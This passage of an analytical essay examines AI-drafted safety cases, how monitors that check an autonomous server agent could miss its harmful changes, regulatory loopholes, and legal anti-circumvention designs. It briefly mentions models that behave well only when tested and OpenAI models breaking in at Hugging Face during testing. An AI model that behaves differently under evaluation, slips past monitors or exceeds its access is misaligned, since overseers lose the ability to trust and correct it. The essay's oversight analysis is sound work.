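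A regulator could reduce such omissions by issuing a template that lists the dangers and the required evidence. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method is supposed to adapt to each system. A template would also make a safety case easier to game, because language models are very good at filling in forms.

### Language models as authors

In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write 70 short assurance cases for a wildfire-monitoring device. The device's maker, a small company, must show that it meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital parts. The agent searched the company's technical documents, then produced claims, arguments and evidence for seven of the Act's requirements.

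Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 pointed to a source and 49 did not. The 49 could help the company find possible gaps in its documentation. But the researchers stress that they measured only whether a reader could trace the evidence, not whether it was correct. A claim can cite a real test report that doesn't support it.

They therefore trained another model to judge whether evidence supported a claim. It was right 88% of the time, but the test set had no more than 30 pairs. Its training examples of "unsupported" claims paired evidence with an unrelated claim, which is much easier to recognise than evidence that is relevant but too weak.

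AI-written cases also seem to resemble human ones more in content than in structure. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared GPT-4o's cases with human-written ones. In the larger of two collections, GPT-4o's cases matched about 75% of the boxes in the human-written cases, but the links between matched boxes scored only 0.50 for similarity, where 1 means identical. In the smaller collection, the figures were 99% and 0.18. However, the original cases had no recorded links, so the researchers had asked GPT-4o to add them afterwards. A different structure also isn't necessarily worse.

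The same researchers trained programs to tell AI-written safety cases from human ones, and the best got about 97% of 72 test cases right. However, 61 of the 72 were written by AI, so a program that always answered "AI" would have been right 85% of the time. In addition, 39 of the 46 human cases in the whole dataset came from a single drone project, in a format that none of the AI cases used, so the programs may partly have learned to recognise that project. Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a human or an AI wrote a safety case, and the Nimrod case shows that humans can write worthless safety cases.

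### Language models as critics and reviewers

Language models can also look for defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 AI-written objections from an earlier study. They concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. One objection was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam.

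Two safety experts scored each objection on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. For cruise control, one expert gave top marks for the "why" to 55 of the 75 objections and the other to 50, so both thought most of the reasons were specific and sensible. But they gave the same score only 56% of the time, about as often as expected by chance given how often each expert used each score. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on objections the experts had agreed about. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but that score can't show which expert was right when they disagreed.

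Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as full reviewers of four human-written safety cases, including one for a drug pump. The models checked whether each argument was understandable, correctly structured, complete and convincing. They produced 960 reviews across three prompt styles and five repetitions.

The models' average ratings ranged from 2.5 to 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed), but the models agreed on individual ratings only about as often as they would have by chance. They also sometimes invented parts of a case or missed duplicated labels.

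A human assessor found the reviews much more informative when the prompt gave more detailed instructions that broke the review into steps. In the pump case, for example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged an unsupported claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of overdose. But the researchers had no complete list of the flaws in each case, so they couldn't measure how many the models missed.

None of these studies tests whether AI-drafted safety cases mislead expert reviewers. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same flaw in cases written by engineers and by a language model, then comparing how often experts find it. Until they do, the concern is based on reasoning about how these documents could go wrong. Most of the models in these experiments are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which probably write more convincing cases and find more flaws.

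### A case that fills every box

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its servers without a person approving each change. A second AI system, the monitor, checks every change before it takes effect. A language model drafts the safety case for this arrangement.

| Box | Content |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The agent can safely make 100,000 changes a month without human approval |
| Strategy | Show that harmful changes are rare and that the monitor blocks nearly all of them |
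| Goal A | Harmful changes are rare |
| Evidence for A | The agent made 2 harmful changes in 10,000 test tasks |
| Goal B | The monitor blocks 99% of harmful changes |
| Evidence for B | The monitor blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful changes written by testers |
| Justification for B | The testers' changes are representative of the agent's |

If one test task corresponds to one change, the agent will make about 20 harmful changes a month. The monitor will miss 1% of them, so one will get through roughly every five months. The company considers this acceptable.

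A reviewer can check whether each piece of evidence could be true while the claim above it was false. This is possible for goal B, because people who set out to write harmful changes tend to write ones they recognise as harmful, while the agent's mistakes may look like ordinary maintenance. The monitor might block 99% of the testers' changes but only half of the agent's, which would let ten harmful changes through each month. The justification is that the two kinds of change are alike, but nothing in the case supports this.

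The company may already have some relevant evidence, because the agent made two harmful changes during testing and the reviewer can ask whether the monitor would have blocked them. If it would have missed both, the 99% figure is hard to believe, since a monitor that good would miss two independent changes only one time in 10,000. If it would have blocked both, the reviewer learns little, since a monitor that blocks only half of harmful changes would still block both a quarter of the time. The company would then need to collect more of the agent's real mistakes.

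### Why a similar model might miss the gap

A reviewing model that checked only the structure would find nothing wrong, because both goals have evidence and the justification box isn't empty. The flaw DeepSeek-R1 found in the pump case was easier to detect because the support was missing altogether.

A reviewing model that resembles the drafting model may accept the justification for the same reason the drafter wrote it. Agreement bias makes this more likely. If each reviewer missed this kind of flaw 30% of the time, two independent reviewers would both miss it 9% of the time, but two that always miss the same flaws would both miss it 30% of the time.

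Using models from different developers might help. The disagreement that Yu and colleagues found suggests that models don't all make the same judgements, although random noise would produce disagreement too. But a company could run the regulator's likely reviewing models on its own drafts and revise the wording until they flagged no more problems. A favourable review would then mainly show that the company had already tested its drafts on the same models.

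### What AI reviewers can add

AI could still have helped with the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems had recorded the hazards it left open, and a language model could have listed them in minutes for an adviser who hadn't read the reports. It could also follow every reference in a 500-page case. Yu and colleagues describe human reviewers having to search such documents for the arguments, and sometimes making only superficial comments about presentation.

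Models are also good at producing many objections. A regulator could tell a model to suggest, for every piece of evidence, how the evidence could be true but the claim false. The model would then have less opportunity to agree with the case, and might well raise the objection about the testers' changes. Barrett and colleagues gave themselves a similar task when they set out to show that DeepMind's system was unsafe.

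Someone would still have to sort the objections, and the disagreement between the two safety experts suggests that this takes judgement. But if a model raised 200 objections and an expert spent 15 minutes on each, sorting them would take 50 hours, far less than the four person-months spent on the DeepMind review. The expert could use some of the time saved to look for problems that the model had missed.

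The company could use AI to answer all 200 objections just as quickly, leaving the reviewer with 200 plausible replies to read. A regulator would do better to ask for records. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers representative logs, monitor outputs and examples of failures and, where possible, let them run the tests themselves. In the invented case, the reviewer needs to see how the monitor handles the agent's own mistakes, which a better-worded justification would not show.

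## Whether regulators can repair rules as fast as AI finds gaps

A company can fix a gap in its own safety case within days, but a gap in a rule stays open to every company until a regulator or legislature changes the wording. AI may help companies find many more gaps in rules. Regulators can use AI too, so whether they can keep up depends largely on which side gains more from it.

### What each side gains

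The LessWrong essay on whether AI policy can rely on law lists advantages for both sides. Regulators set the terms of legal disputes and could, for example, send arguments about AI rules to a specialist body prepared for a very large number of cases. They can also test draft rules in private. According to the essay, six months of exclusive access to the strongest models could give them a lasting lead. Governments can outspend most companies.

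Companies adopt new tools sooner than regulators do and can keep their conduct private, while regulators have to publish their rules. If a government drafts a bill with the best model of early 2027, companies may be able to search the text for gaps with a better one by the time the law takes effect. The regulator also has to close every gap, because a company needs only one that works.

The author's optimism about well-prepared regulators is more convincing for tax than for AI. A tax authority could well have a better model than a landlord's adviser, but an AI developer can use its newest model before any government sees it, unless the law requires early access. Regulators would also find it difficult to test statutes privately, because legislatures usually debate bills in public. Private testing would work better for guidance and technical thresholds, which officials can test before they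 publish a draft.

### How many loopholes are open at once

A simple model shows why speed matters:

open loopholes = loopholes found per year × years to repair each one

| Found per year | Time to repair | Open on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 months | 6 |
| 40 | 18 months | 60 |
| 40 | 8 weeks | About 6 |

Little's law, a standard formula, gives the average number of open loopholes as the rate at which companies find them multiplied by the average time regulators take to close them. In an invented example, companies find four loopholes a year and regulators take eighteen months to close each one, so six are open on average. If AI made companies ten times faster at finding loopholes, regulators would have to cut the repair time to about eight weeks to keep that average at six.

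In the model, a loophole stays open until someone repairs it. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives a reason to accept this assumption. When traders buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, their trades push the two prices together until the opportunity disappears. Using a legal loophole does not close it. Under Basel I, for instance, a 364-day credit line needed no capital, however many banks offered one.

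The model also assumes that each repair takes the same time however many are waiting, which is too optimistic for an office with a fixed number of staff. An office that can finish ten repairs a year can keep up with four discoveries a year. If there are forty discoveries a year, the backlog grows by thirty a year and doesn't level off at sixty.

Repairs can also open new loopholes. If every two repairs opened one new loophole, each year's four discoveries would lead to eight loopholes in total (4 + 2 + 1 and so on), and twelve would be open on average instead of six. Other repairs, like many of the automatic patches in SocioHack, fail to close the old loophole.

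However, the model overstates the damage if a rule has a limited number of loopholes. Suppose it has 20. Companies would find them all in five years at four a year, or in six months at forty a year. Each loophole stays open for 18 months either way, so the total exposure is 30 loophole-years at both rates. AI would cause the damage sooner without increasing it, and at the faster rate the rule would have no loopholes left after two years.

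One repair can also close many loopholes. If forty discoveries are ten versions each of four tricks, repairing each trick rather than each version brings the average back to six.

### Rules that a single loophole can defeat

The average number of open loopholes matters less for a safety rule that fails as soon as one dangerous system gets round it. If companies find loopholes independently and at random times, the chance that none is open is e^(−n), where n is the average number open. With an average of six, that chance is about 1 in 400. Increasing the average to sixty would make little difference, because the rule already has an open loophole nearly all the time.

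AI would do more harm to a rule that has mostly worked. Suppose people found one loophole in it every ten years on average, and regulators took 18 months to repair each one. An average of 0.15 loopholes would be open at any time, and the rule would have no known loophole 86% of the time. If AI made discovery ten times faster and repair took just as long, that share would fall to 22%.

### How long repairs take

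Past repairs have often taken years. Pollman (2019) notes in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* that Amazon avoided sales tax for its first fifteen years, which gave it a price advantage of 8–10% over local shops. New York's mayor failed to limit Uber's growth in 2015, and the city did not cap the number of ride-hailing vehicles until 2018. The US Commerce Department took only about a year to extend its export rules to Nvidia's A800 chip. These are individual cases, and typical repairs may be faster, since people write less about loopholes that a regulator closed in a month.

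People could notice some of these problems without AI. Amazon's customers could see from their receipts that they had paid no sales tax, so most of the delay must have come from deciding what to do about it.

Formal procedure limits how much AI can speed up repairs. Suppose an 18-month repair consists of six months to notice the loophole, three to understand it and draft a change, and nine to consult, vote and bring the change into force. If AI halved the first stage and cut the second to a week, the repair would still take about a year. If forty loopholes were discovered each year, about 41 would be open at any time on average.

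Some agencies can shorten the last stage. The LessWrong essay cites the American offices that run export controls and financial sanctions, which can put a rule into force before collecting comments. Its author acknowledges that this leaves companies confused about what to do and what the terms mean. The EU usually takes longer. Its July 2026 revision of the AI Act banned systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, but 高 reports that the ban applied only from 2 December.

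A government can also make a loophole less valuable without closing it. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, which spares it many of the costs of employing them. New York set a minimum wage for these drivers. Pollman says this raised their pay by about 23% on average and so reduced what Uber gained from the classification.

### The people available to AI regulators

The EU has few people to notice loopholes in its AI rules or propose repairs. The AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a September New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Times also found that staffing and budget limits had held back enforcement.

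The same report describes a gap in the AI Act that nobody had to search for. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. More staff would help the EU investigate such incidents, but only a court ruling or a change to the law could settle what the exemption means.

Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to employ 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech news item. Until the staff grows, AI Founders expects the Commission to act mainly on complaints rather than check companies systematically. A company that games a rule in its internal records would then be unlikely to be caught unless an employee reported it. The Commission has opened a confidential channel for such reports.

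National authorities are behind schedule too. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's argument that the Act is powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face massive fines and even bans. Large fines help a small office, because punishing one company can deter the others. But a fine requires a breach, and a company that has used a loophole will argue that it broke no rule. The threat therefore deters evasion much more than creative compliance.

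The small number of companies also helps regulators. If the code of practice's safety chapter applies to only about 5 to 15 companies, as its drafters intended, a unit of 40 has roughly three to eight people for each. No tax authority could give each taxpayer that much attention. Observers expect many more models to pass the compute threshold, which would shrink this advantage.

### Testing a law before it takes effect

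Governments already use AI to look for people who break rules. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report for a US federal advisory body, describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission uses AI to search for suspicious filings and insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with AI to choose which facilities to inspect. One survey found 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies in 2020, and another found over 1,200 current and planned uses two years later. NASA and the Commerce Department had the most uses in the second survey, so the total is a poor measure of how much AI was helping to enforce the law.

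Researchers have given less attention to searching a law for loopholes before anyone uses them. Fratrič and colleagues found only a handful of studies that tried to expose tax loopholes in advance. In 2022, the researchers who later tested AI on American tax schemes published an article on how to find such loopholes proactively. They predicted that AI would be able to invent tax avoidance strategies from legal texts alone, and in November 2025 TaxProf Blog quoted them as saying, "That day has arrived." A finance ministry could use the same kind of model to search its own draft laws for loopholes.

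The European Commission may be slow to do this. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* reports that outside advisers recommended in October 2026 that the Commission appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year. A company could go through several generations of models in that time, although the proposals concern the Commission's administration in general, not the testing of draft laws.

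Even an imperfect search could remove many loopholes. Suppose a draft contains 20 loopholes and each search has a 60% chance of finding each one. On average, a single search would leave eight, and three independent searches would leave one or two (20 × 0.4³ ≈ 1.3). Officials would still have to decide which of the model's suggestions were real loopholes, and fixing them all would make the law longer.

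If companies later searched the law with the same model the government had used, they might miss the same loopholes. Shared blind spots, which are a danger in reviewing safety cases, would here protect the rule until a better model became available.

### A tax planner and an auditor that keep adapting

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote a program that simulates how tax schemes and audit policies change in response to each other. Their paper, *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016), addresses the problem that when a tax authority stops one scheme, another replaces it and may be more profitable. They hoped tax authorities could use the program to anticipate which schemes a new audit policy would encourage.

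In an MIT thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Bhattacharya (2025) used one language model as a tax planner and another as an auditor. The planner proposed transactions that would reduce tax and arouse less suspicion, and the auditor wrote patterns for detecting avoidance.

Both studies used a scheme called iBOB, short for "Installment Bogus Optional Basis". Suppose a partnership owns a building that cost $1 million and is now worth $3 million. One business sells its share of the partnership to another business with the same owner. The buyer promises to pay in instalments, which postpones tax on the gain. An optional tax election then lets the partnership treat the building as if it had cost close to $3 million. When the partnership sells the building to an outsider for that price, it reports almost no gain.

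The planner consistently found iBOB transactions, including variants that worked better than the known ones. The auditor learned to write more precise patterns and adjusted them as the planner changed its approach. In the simulation, the advantage shifted back and forth between avoidance and enforcement.

The auditor kept recovering, which is encouraging for regulators. But such simulations usually let both sides adapt at a similar pace. If a company could change its scheme ten times for each change the auditor made, it would probably be ahead of the auditor most of the time. Both studies also focused on one known scheme, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues think it is unclear whether the earlier simulations would work on a larger scale.

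The auditor in the thesis also had an easier job than a legislature, because it could change what it looked for without changing the law. A real tax authority can do this too, so better detection may be the fastest response to a new scheme. But the authority still needs the data, and Hemberg and colleagues name hidden data as one obstacle to enforcement. If the scheme turns out to be legal, detecting it is only the first step, because the rule still has to change.

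### Whether companies lack ideas

All of this assumes that companies would use more loopholes if they found more. Pollman points out that gaps and differences between laws are "in abundant supply around the world" and asks why companies don't exploit them more often. If companies already know of many loopholes they don't use, finding ten times as many might change very little.

Pollman describes a 2010 explanation by the legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in which five constraints discourage companies from exploiting legal gaps. AI would probably affect these constraints in different ways.

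| Constraint | What holds companies back | Likely effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Anti-avoidance rules and tests of economic substance | Cheaper justifications, but no help where the law requires real financial risk |
| Transaction costs | Finding partners, bargaining with them and monitoring them | Cheaper searching and drafting, but partners still have to agree |
| Professional | Lawyers' concern for their reputation | Weaker if no outside lawyer has to approve the scheme |
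| Ethical | Advisers' moral limits | Depends on what the model refuses to do |
| Political | The goodwill a company needs from officials | Little change |

The LessWrong essay describes Fleischer's constraints more narrowly, as the costs of transactions, secrecy, information and dealing with other parties, and its author thinks AI lowers all of them. AI probably does lower the cost of information. But even with unlimited free advice, Enron could still have lacked an investor willing to risk money on Chewco.

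Fleischer wrote that the professional and ethical constraints might be "almost trivial" in practice, because companies exploit legal gaps so often. If so, replacing a human adviser with a model removes little protection. Lehman had trouble finding a law firm to approve Repo 105, which suggests that lawyers' caution sometimes matters, though it didn't stop the bank.

Pollman adds public acceptance to the list. In 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, partly because other parts of the company had used software called Greyball to avoid regulators. Greyball identified officials posing as customers and showed them a fake version of the app. Uber won a shorter licence than normal on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to changes that included an independent board to oversee its British business. Greyball was closer to evasion than to creative compliance, but Pollman thinks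 aggressive use of legal gaps can provoke a similar reaction.

That reaction depends on the public knowing what the company did. People could see Uber's cars on their streets and read about Greyball in the newspapers. They are much less likely to learn that an AI developer chose a favourable way to count its training computation or described a failed test as an exploratory run.

Pollman points out that laws also come in bundles. A company that moves abroad to escape one rule has to accept the new country's other laws, and may lose access to investors and skilled staff. AI advice doesn't change this, so it probably helps companies less with relocation than with paperwork.

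These constraints protect some AI rules much better than others. To get below an export limit, a chip company has to design and manufacture a new product, then find customers who want it. A developer that distils a large model into a smaller one, or writes a vague safety framework, needs no partner, outside legal opinion or public announcement. The main restraint is its own reluctance, which comes partly from wanting to stay on good terms with regulators. The largest developers will probably deal with the same officials for years and have a lot of goodwill to lose. A small company that can only now afford this kind of advice has much less.

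## Legal designs that look past the wording of a rule

A company's reluctance to use a loophole is a weak safeguard on its own. Lawmakers can strengthen it by making legal consequences depend on something other than a rule's wording, such as the purpose of a deal or the harm a product causes.

To compare these designs, suppose a law puts safety duties on any company that uses more than 100 units of computation to train a model. Kestrel, a developer, wants a model that needs 150. It uses 80 units to train the model partway, then sells it to Merlin, a new company owned by Kestrel's investors. Merlin uses another 70 units to finish the training and licenses the model back to Kestrel, which sells access to the public. Neither company has used more than 100 units, so on a literal reading neither has any duties. Prebble and Prebble describe a land sale by Bowater that worked in much the same way.

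Kestrel needs Merlin because a simpler split would be easy to ban. California's SB 53, for example, counts the original training run together with any later training the developer does on the model, so pausing halfway would not lower the total.

### Clauses against circumvention

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has one of the most detailed anti-circumvention clauses outside tax law. The Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. A big technology company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Article 13 bars a company from acting to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get below these thresholds. If a company split a marketplace with 60 million users into two apps with 30 million each to avoid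 designation, the European Commission could designate it anyway. The Commission can also demand any information it needs as soon as it suspects such a split.

Article 13 still applies after designation. A gatekeeper may not undermine its duties through contracts, technology or interface design, and it may not make a service worse for people who use their new rights. If it tries, the Commission can specify what it must do instead. The clause therefore covers relabelling as well as splitting and staying under thresholds. The title of Franck and Peitz (2023), *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, aptly describes the problem the clause addresses.

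Enforcement still takes time when a law looks past the wording of its rules. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Apple allowed this but attached restrictions, and in April 2025 the European Commission fined it €500 million, finding that the restrictions kept developers from fully benefiting from this right. The investigation had taken 13 months, and Apple appealed the decision.

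The Act also lets companies argue openly that a threshold wrongly covers them. According to a European Union document, Apple reported in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had reached the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and customers. The Commission then had 45 working days to decide whether the argument deserved a full investigation. A company with this option has less reason to restructure itself in secret.

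AI law has only fragments of such a clause. A recital to the EU's AI Act, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, says that the Act covers some foreign companies "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". This addresses companies that move abroad, since the Act applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output. The introduction to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice says that the chapter should be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. American export law forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" its controls, but selling a chip below a published limit is hard to call evasion, so the Commerce Department dealt with Nvidia's A800 by rewriting the chip limits.

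The most explicit wording was in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have told courts to ignore the legal separation between related companies if the companies had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure would stop victims or the state from recovering money.

A version of Article 13 for computation would let the regulator add Kestrel's 80 units to Merlin's 70. The phrase "in order to" would be difficult to apply, because Kestrel will deny that it split the work for this purpose. Before the deal, an AI system could write board papers explaining that Merlin had better engineers, cheaper electricity or keener investors, so that these would look like the real reasons.

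Lawmakers can avoid some of this by asking what changed instead of why. In a New Zealand tax case that Prebble and Prebble discuss, Lord Templeman distinguished someone who pays less tax because they earned or kept less from someone who gets the reduction without bearing the loss that is supposed to qualify them for it. By the same test, a developer that stops at 80 units of computation and sells the weaker model has given something up. Whatever its board papers contain, Kestrel has not, because it sells a model trained with 150 units.

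These designs burden companies that divide work for ordinary reasons. A start-up that buys an unfinished model from an unrelated company and improves it could take on the duties of a much larger developer. If the test depends on purpose, the start-up has to pay a lawyer to show that its purpose was innocent. If the test depends on the result, the start-up knows whether the rule applies, but it may have to comply even though its purpose was innocent.

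### False statements and signed certificates

SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The word "misleading" probably covers statements that are true but selective, such as a report that leaves out failed tests. A developer probably also breaks this rule if it times its tests to avoid a bad result and then presents the results as typical.

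The ban has an exception for statements a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects an honest company that turns out to be wrong, but it also gives a dishonest one a reason to collect evidence of good faith. AI can produce a long record that looks like careful deliberation. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

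Kestrel can escape a ban on misleading statements by saying nothing. Requiring a certificate closes that gap because somebody has to make a statement. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify that they know of no material untruth in its accounts and that the accounts "fairly present" its finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission explained that fair presentation means more than following accounting rules. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to ten years, or twenty if the act was wilful.

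Lehman's executives signed these certificates throughout the years the bank used Repo 105. Valukas thought there was enough evidence to sue the former chief executive and three former finance chiefs over misleading accounts, but the US authorities never prosecuted any of them. One weakness of the certificates is that a chief executive can sign only for what they know. Large companies deal with this by collecting signed assurances from lower-level managers, which later help the executive show that they acted reasonably. If AI writes the assurances, the executive may have more documents to point to without knowing any more about what is in the model.

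SB 1047 would have done something similar for AI by requiring a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a compliance statement every year. An early version exposed signatories to perjury charges, but the legislature removed that provision after developers objected.

An executive can honestly write "80" on a form that requires the amount of computation Kestrel used, but the only truthful answer is 150 if the form requires the total that anyone used to train each model Kestrel sells. Honest companies that keep good records can report that total with little effort. But a developer that builds on somebody else's model may not know the full figure, and personal penalties could make its executives refuse to sign even when nothing is wrong.

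### Forbidden until approved

Under most AI laws now in force, a company may sell a model unless the regulator finds a reason to stop it. Under licensing, the company may not sell until it has shown that its model meets the standard, so a doubtful argument counts against the company. In 2023 Microsoft proposed licensing for powerful AI models, as GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* reported.

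Licensing also changes what happens when officials can't keep up. Suppose forty models a year need review and the office can examine ten properly. The other thirty reach the public without a proper check if companies only have to file reports, but have to wait if companies need a licence. The law has to state clearly that unreviewed models must wait, because some approval systems treat silence as consent. In American merger control, for example, companies may usually complete a deal after 30 days if the authorities have not asked for more information. A company could exploit that rule by filing a very long application in a busy month.

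LawAI proposes a strict form of licensing for the US government's own AI. Congress would list sensitive uses, such as domestic intelligence and criminal investigations, and ban AI from them by default. To use a system for one of these, the president would send Congress a description of it, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to operate it. Congress would then pass a law approving that deployment alone. The law could set an end date and cancel the approval automatically if the government broke any condition. LawAI prefers this to general rules because it thinks judging claims about a particular system is much easier than writing rules for every possible one.

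Agencies could still game licensing under this proposal. They would be allowed to test and develop systems without approval, since otherwise they would have nothing to submit, and Congress would approve most narrow AI systems in advance. An agency could therefore call a working system a test, or split a broad system into several narrow ones. LawAI thinks careful drafting can solve the first problem. It takes more seriously the objection that a gridlocked Congress would be too slow and lacks technical staff, and suggests giving Congress its own AI research office.

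Exemptions cause similar trouble in medicine. An American company can often sell a medical device without clinical trials if the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, used this route to sell a metal hip implant, which it recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. The EU's code of practice lightens some duties for AI models that are as safe as an existing one. AI could cheaply draft persuasive arguments for equivalence, and small differences from one model to the next could add up to a large one.

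Whether licensing stops Kestrel depends on what needs a licence. If only training runs above 100 units need one, the split still works. If every company needs a licence to sell a general-purpose model, Kestrel has to explain where its model came from, and the regulator can refuse the licence until it is satisfied. This broader requirement also covers harmless models. A safe developer that waits three months for a licence loses three months of sales, and a small one may run out of money first. Large companies can afford to wait, so licensing may also protect them from competitors.

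### Paying for harm whatever the paperwork says

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, even if it followed every regulation. American courts have long accepted that following a rule or custom doesn't prove a company was careful. In 1932 an appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No statute required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them.

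A model that behaves well only when tested is unlikely to shield its developer from liability, because harm happens in ordinary use. If a model behaves well in every evaluation and then helps someone attack a hospital's computers, its developer can still face a lawsuit. Whether the model falls below the compute threshold doesn't matter either, unless the law makes the threshold part of the claim.

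However, courts usually ask whether a company was negligent, which depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article that LawAI summarises, expects developers to argue that the chain of events was too novel or obscure for anyone to predict. It replies that AI systems are opaque partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over predictability, so courts should relax the foreseeability test in the victim's favour. Otherwise, a developer could defend itself with an AI-compiled record showing that its experts had considered hundreds of dangers but not the exact one that occurred.

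Strict liability avoids this argument by making the company pay whether or not it was careless. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, moves in this direction. Victims must show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was at fault. If the maker withholds relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a maker can no longer gain by keeping poor records or hiding an important one.

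Liability works much less well against a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.4%. The safeguard prevents $12 million of expected harm (0.6% of $2 billion), so a company that would pay for the whole disaster should buy it. But a company with only $300 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses by only $1.8 million (0.6% of $300 million), which is less than the $5 million cost.

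Splitting a company in two makes this worse. Kestrel could have Merlin sell the model directly and leave Merlin with almost no assets. Victims would then have to persuade a court to hold Merlin's owners liable, which American courts rarely do unless the owners have abused the company's separate status. The clause in SB 1047 would have helped victims do this. Lawmakers could also require insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake examines the model before anyone is hurt.

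Under liability law, honest companies have to pay insurance premiums and defend lawsuits, including some weak ones, which AI will also make cheaper to draft. The larger problem is that courts act after the harm is done. They can compensate the victims of a small accident but have no useful remedy for a catastrophe.

### Disclosing a new reading of a rule

A duty to disclose would require a developer to tell the regulator when it relies on an unconfirmed interpretation that frees it from an obligation. Tax promoters in Britain already have to disclose certain schemes. No AI law has an equivalent, though one might have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had told the state beforehand that it read its framework as requiring extra safeguards only for more independent models, officials could have objected before the release, and nobody would have had to guess later what the wording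 originally meant.

The duty shortens the time a loophole stays open, because the regulator no longer has to discover it. The duty does not block any particular kind of gaming. In the earlier example of an 18-month repair, it took six months to notice the problem, and prompt disclosure would save nearly all of that time.

Kestrel would have to report that it reads "company" to mean each legal entity separately. Kestrel could reply that this reading isn't new, and an AI system could probably find an old case to support that. A better rule would require disclosure whenever the duty would apply under another reasonable reading, whether or not Kestrel's reading is new. Kestrel might also disclose 300 harmless interpretations along with this one. The regulator could limit the number of pages, rank the disclosures by how much computation or revenue each one removes from the law's coverage, or use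 AI to sort them.

A human adviser who invents a scheme knows it, but a company that asks an AI system for the cheapest lawful way to train a model may adopt a new reading of a rule without anyone noticing. Tax authorities have seldom faced this problem. The duty to disclose would have to cover what a reasonable check of the AI's advice would have revealed. The burden on an honest company is modest, mostly legal time and some worry about trade secrets, and lawmakers could reduce it further by promising lower penalties for any reading that a company disclosed in good faith.

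### When each design would reach Kestrel

The designs differ most in when they take effect and in what somebody has to find out first.

| Design | Earliest point at which it affects the split | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-circumvention clause | After an investigation, with the model probably on sale | Evidence linking Merlin's work to Kestrel's |
| Signed certificate | The next filing date | A question that covers Merlin's computation |
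| Licence to sell | Before the first sale | Officials who can judge the application |
| Liability | After somebody is harmed | A defendant able to pay |
| Duty to disclose | Before training, if the law sets that deadline | Kestrel's honesty, or an informant |

Some of these designs work much better in pairs. An anti-circumvention clause is slow because the regulator must first find the split, which a certificate stating total computation would reveal. With a disclosure duty alone, the regulator only learns that the loophole exists. With the clause as well, the regulator can reply that the split won't count, without waiting for a new law. Two paragraphs of legislation could do this, and they would burden honest companies far less than requiring a licence for every model. Kestrel could still lie about Merlin, but a lie on a form can also defeat a licensing requirement.

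### Letting AI apply the standard

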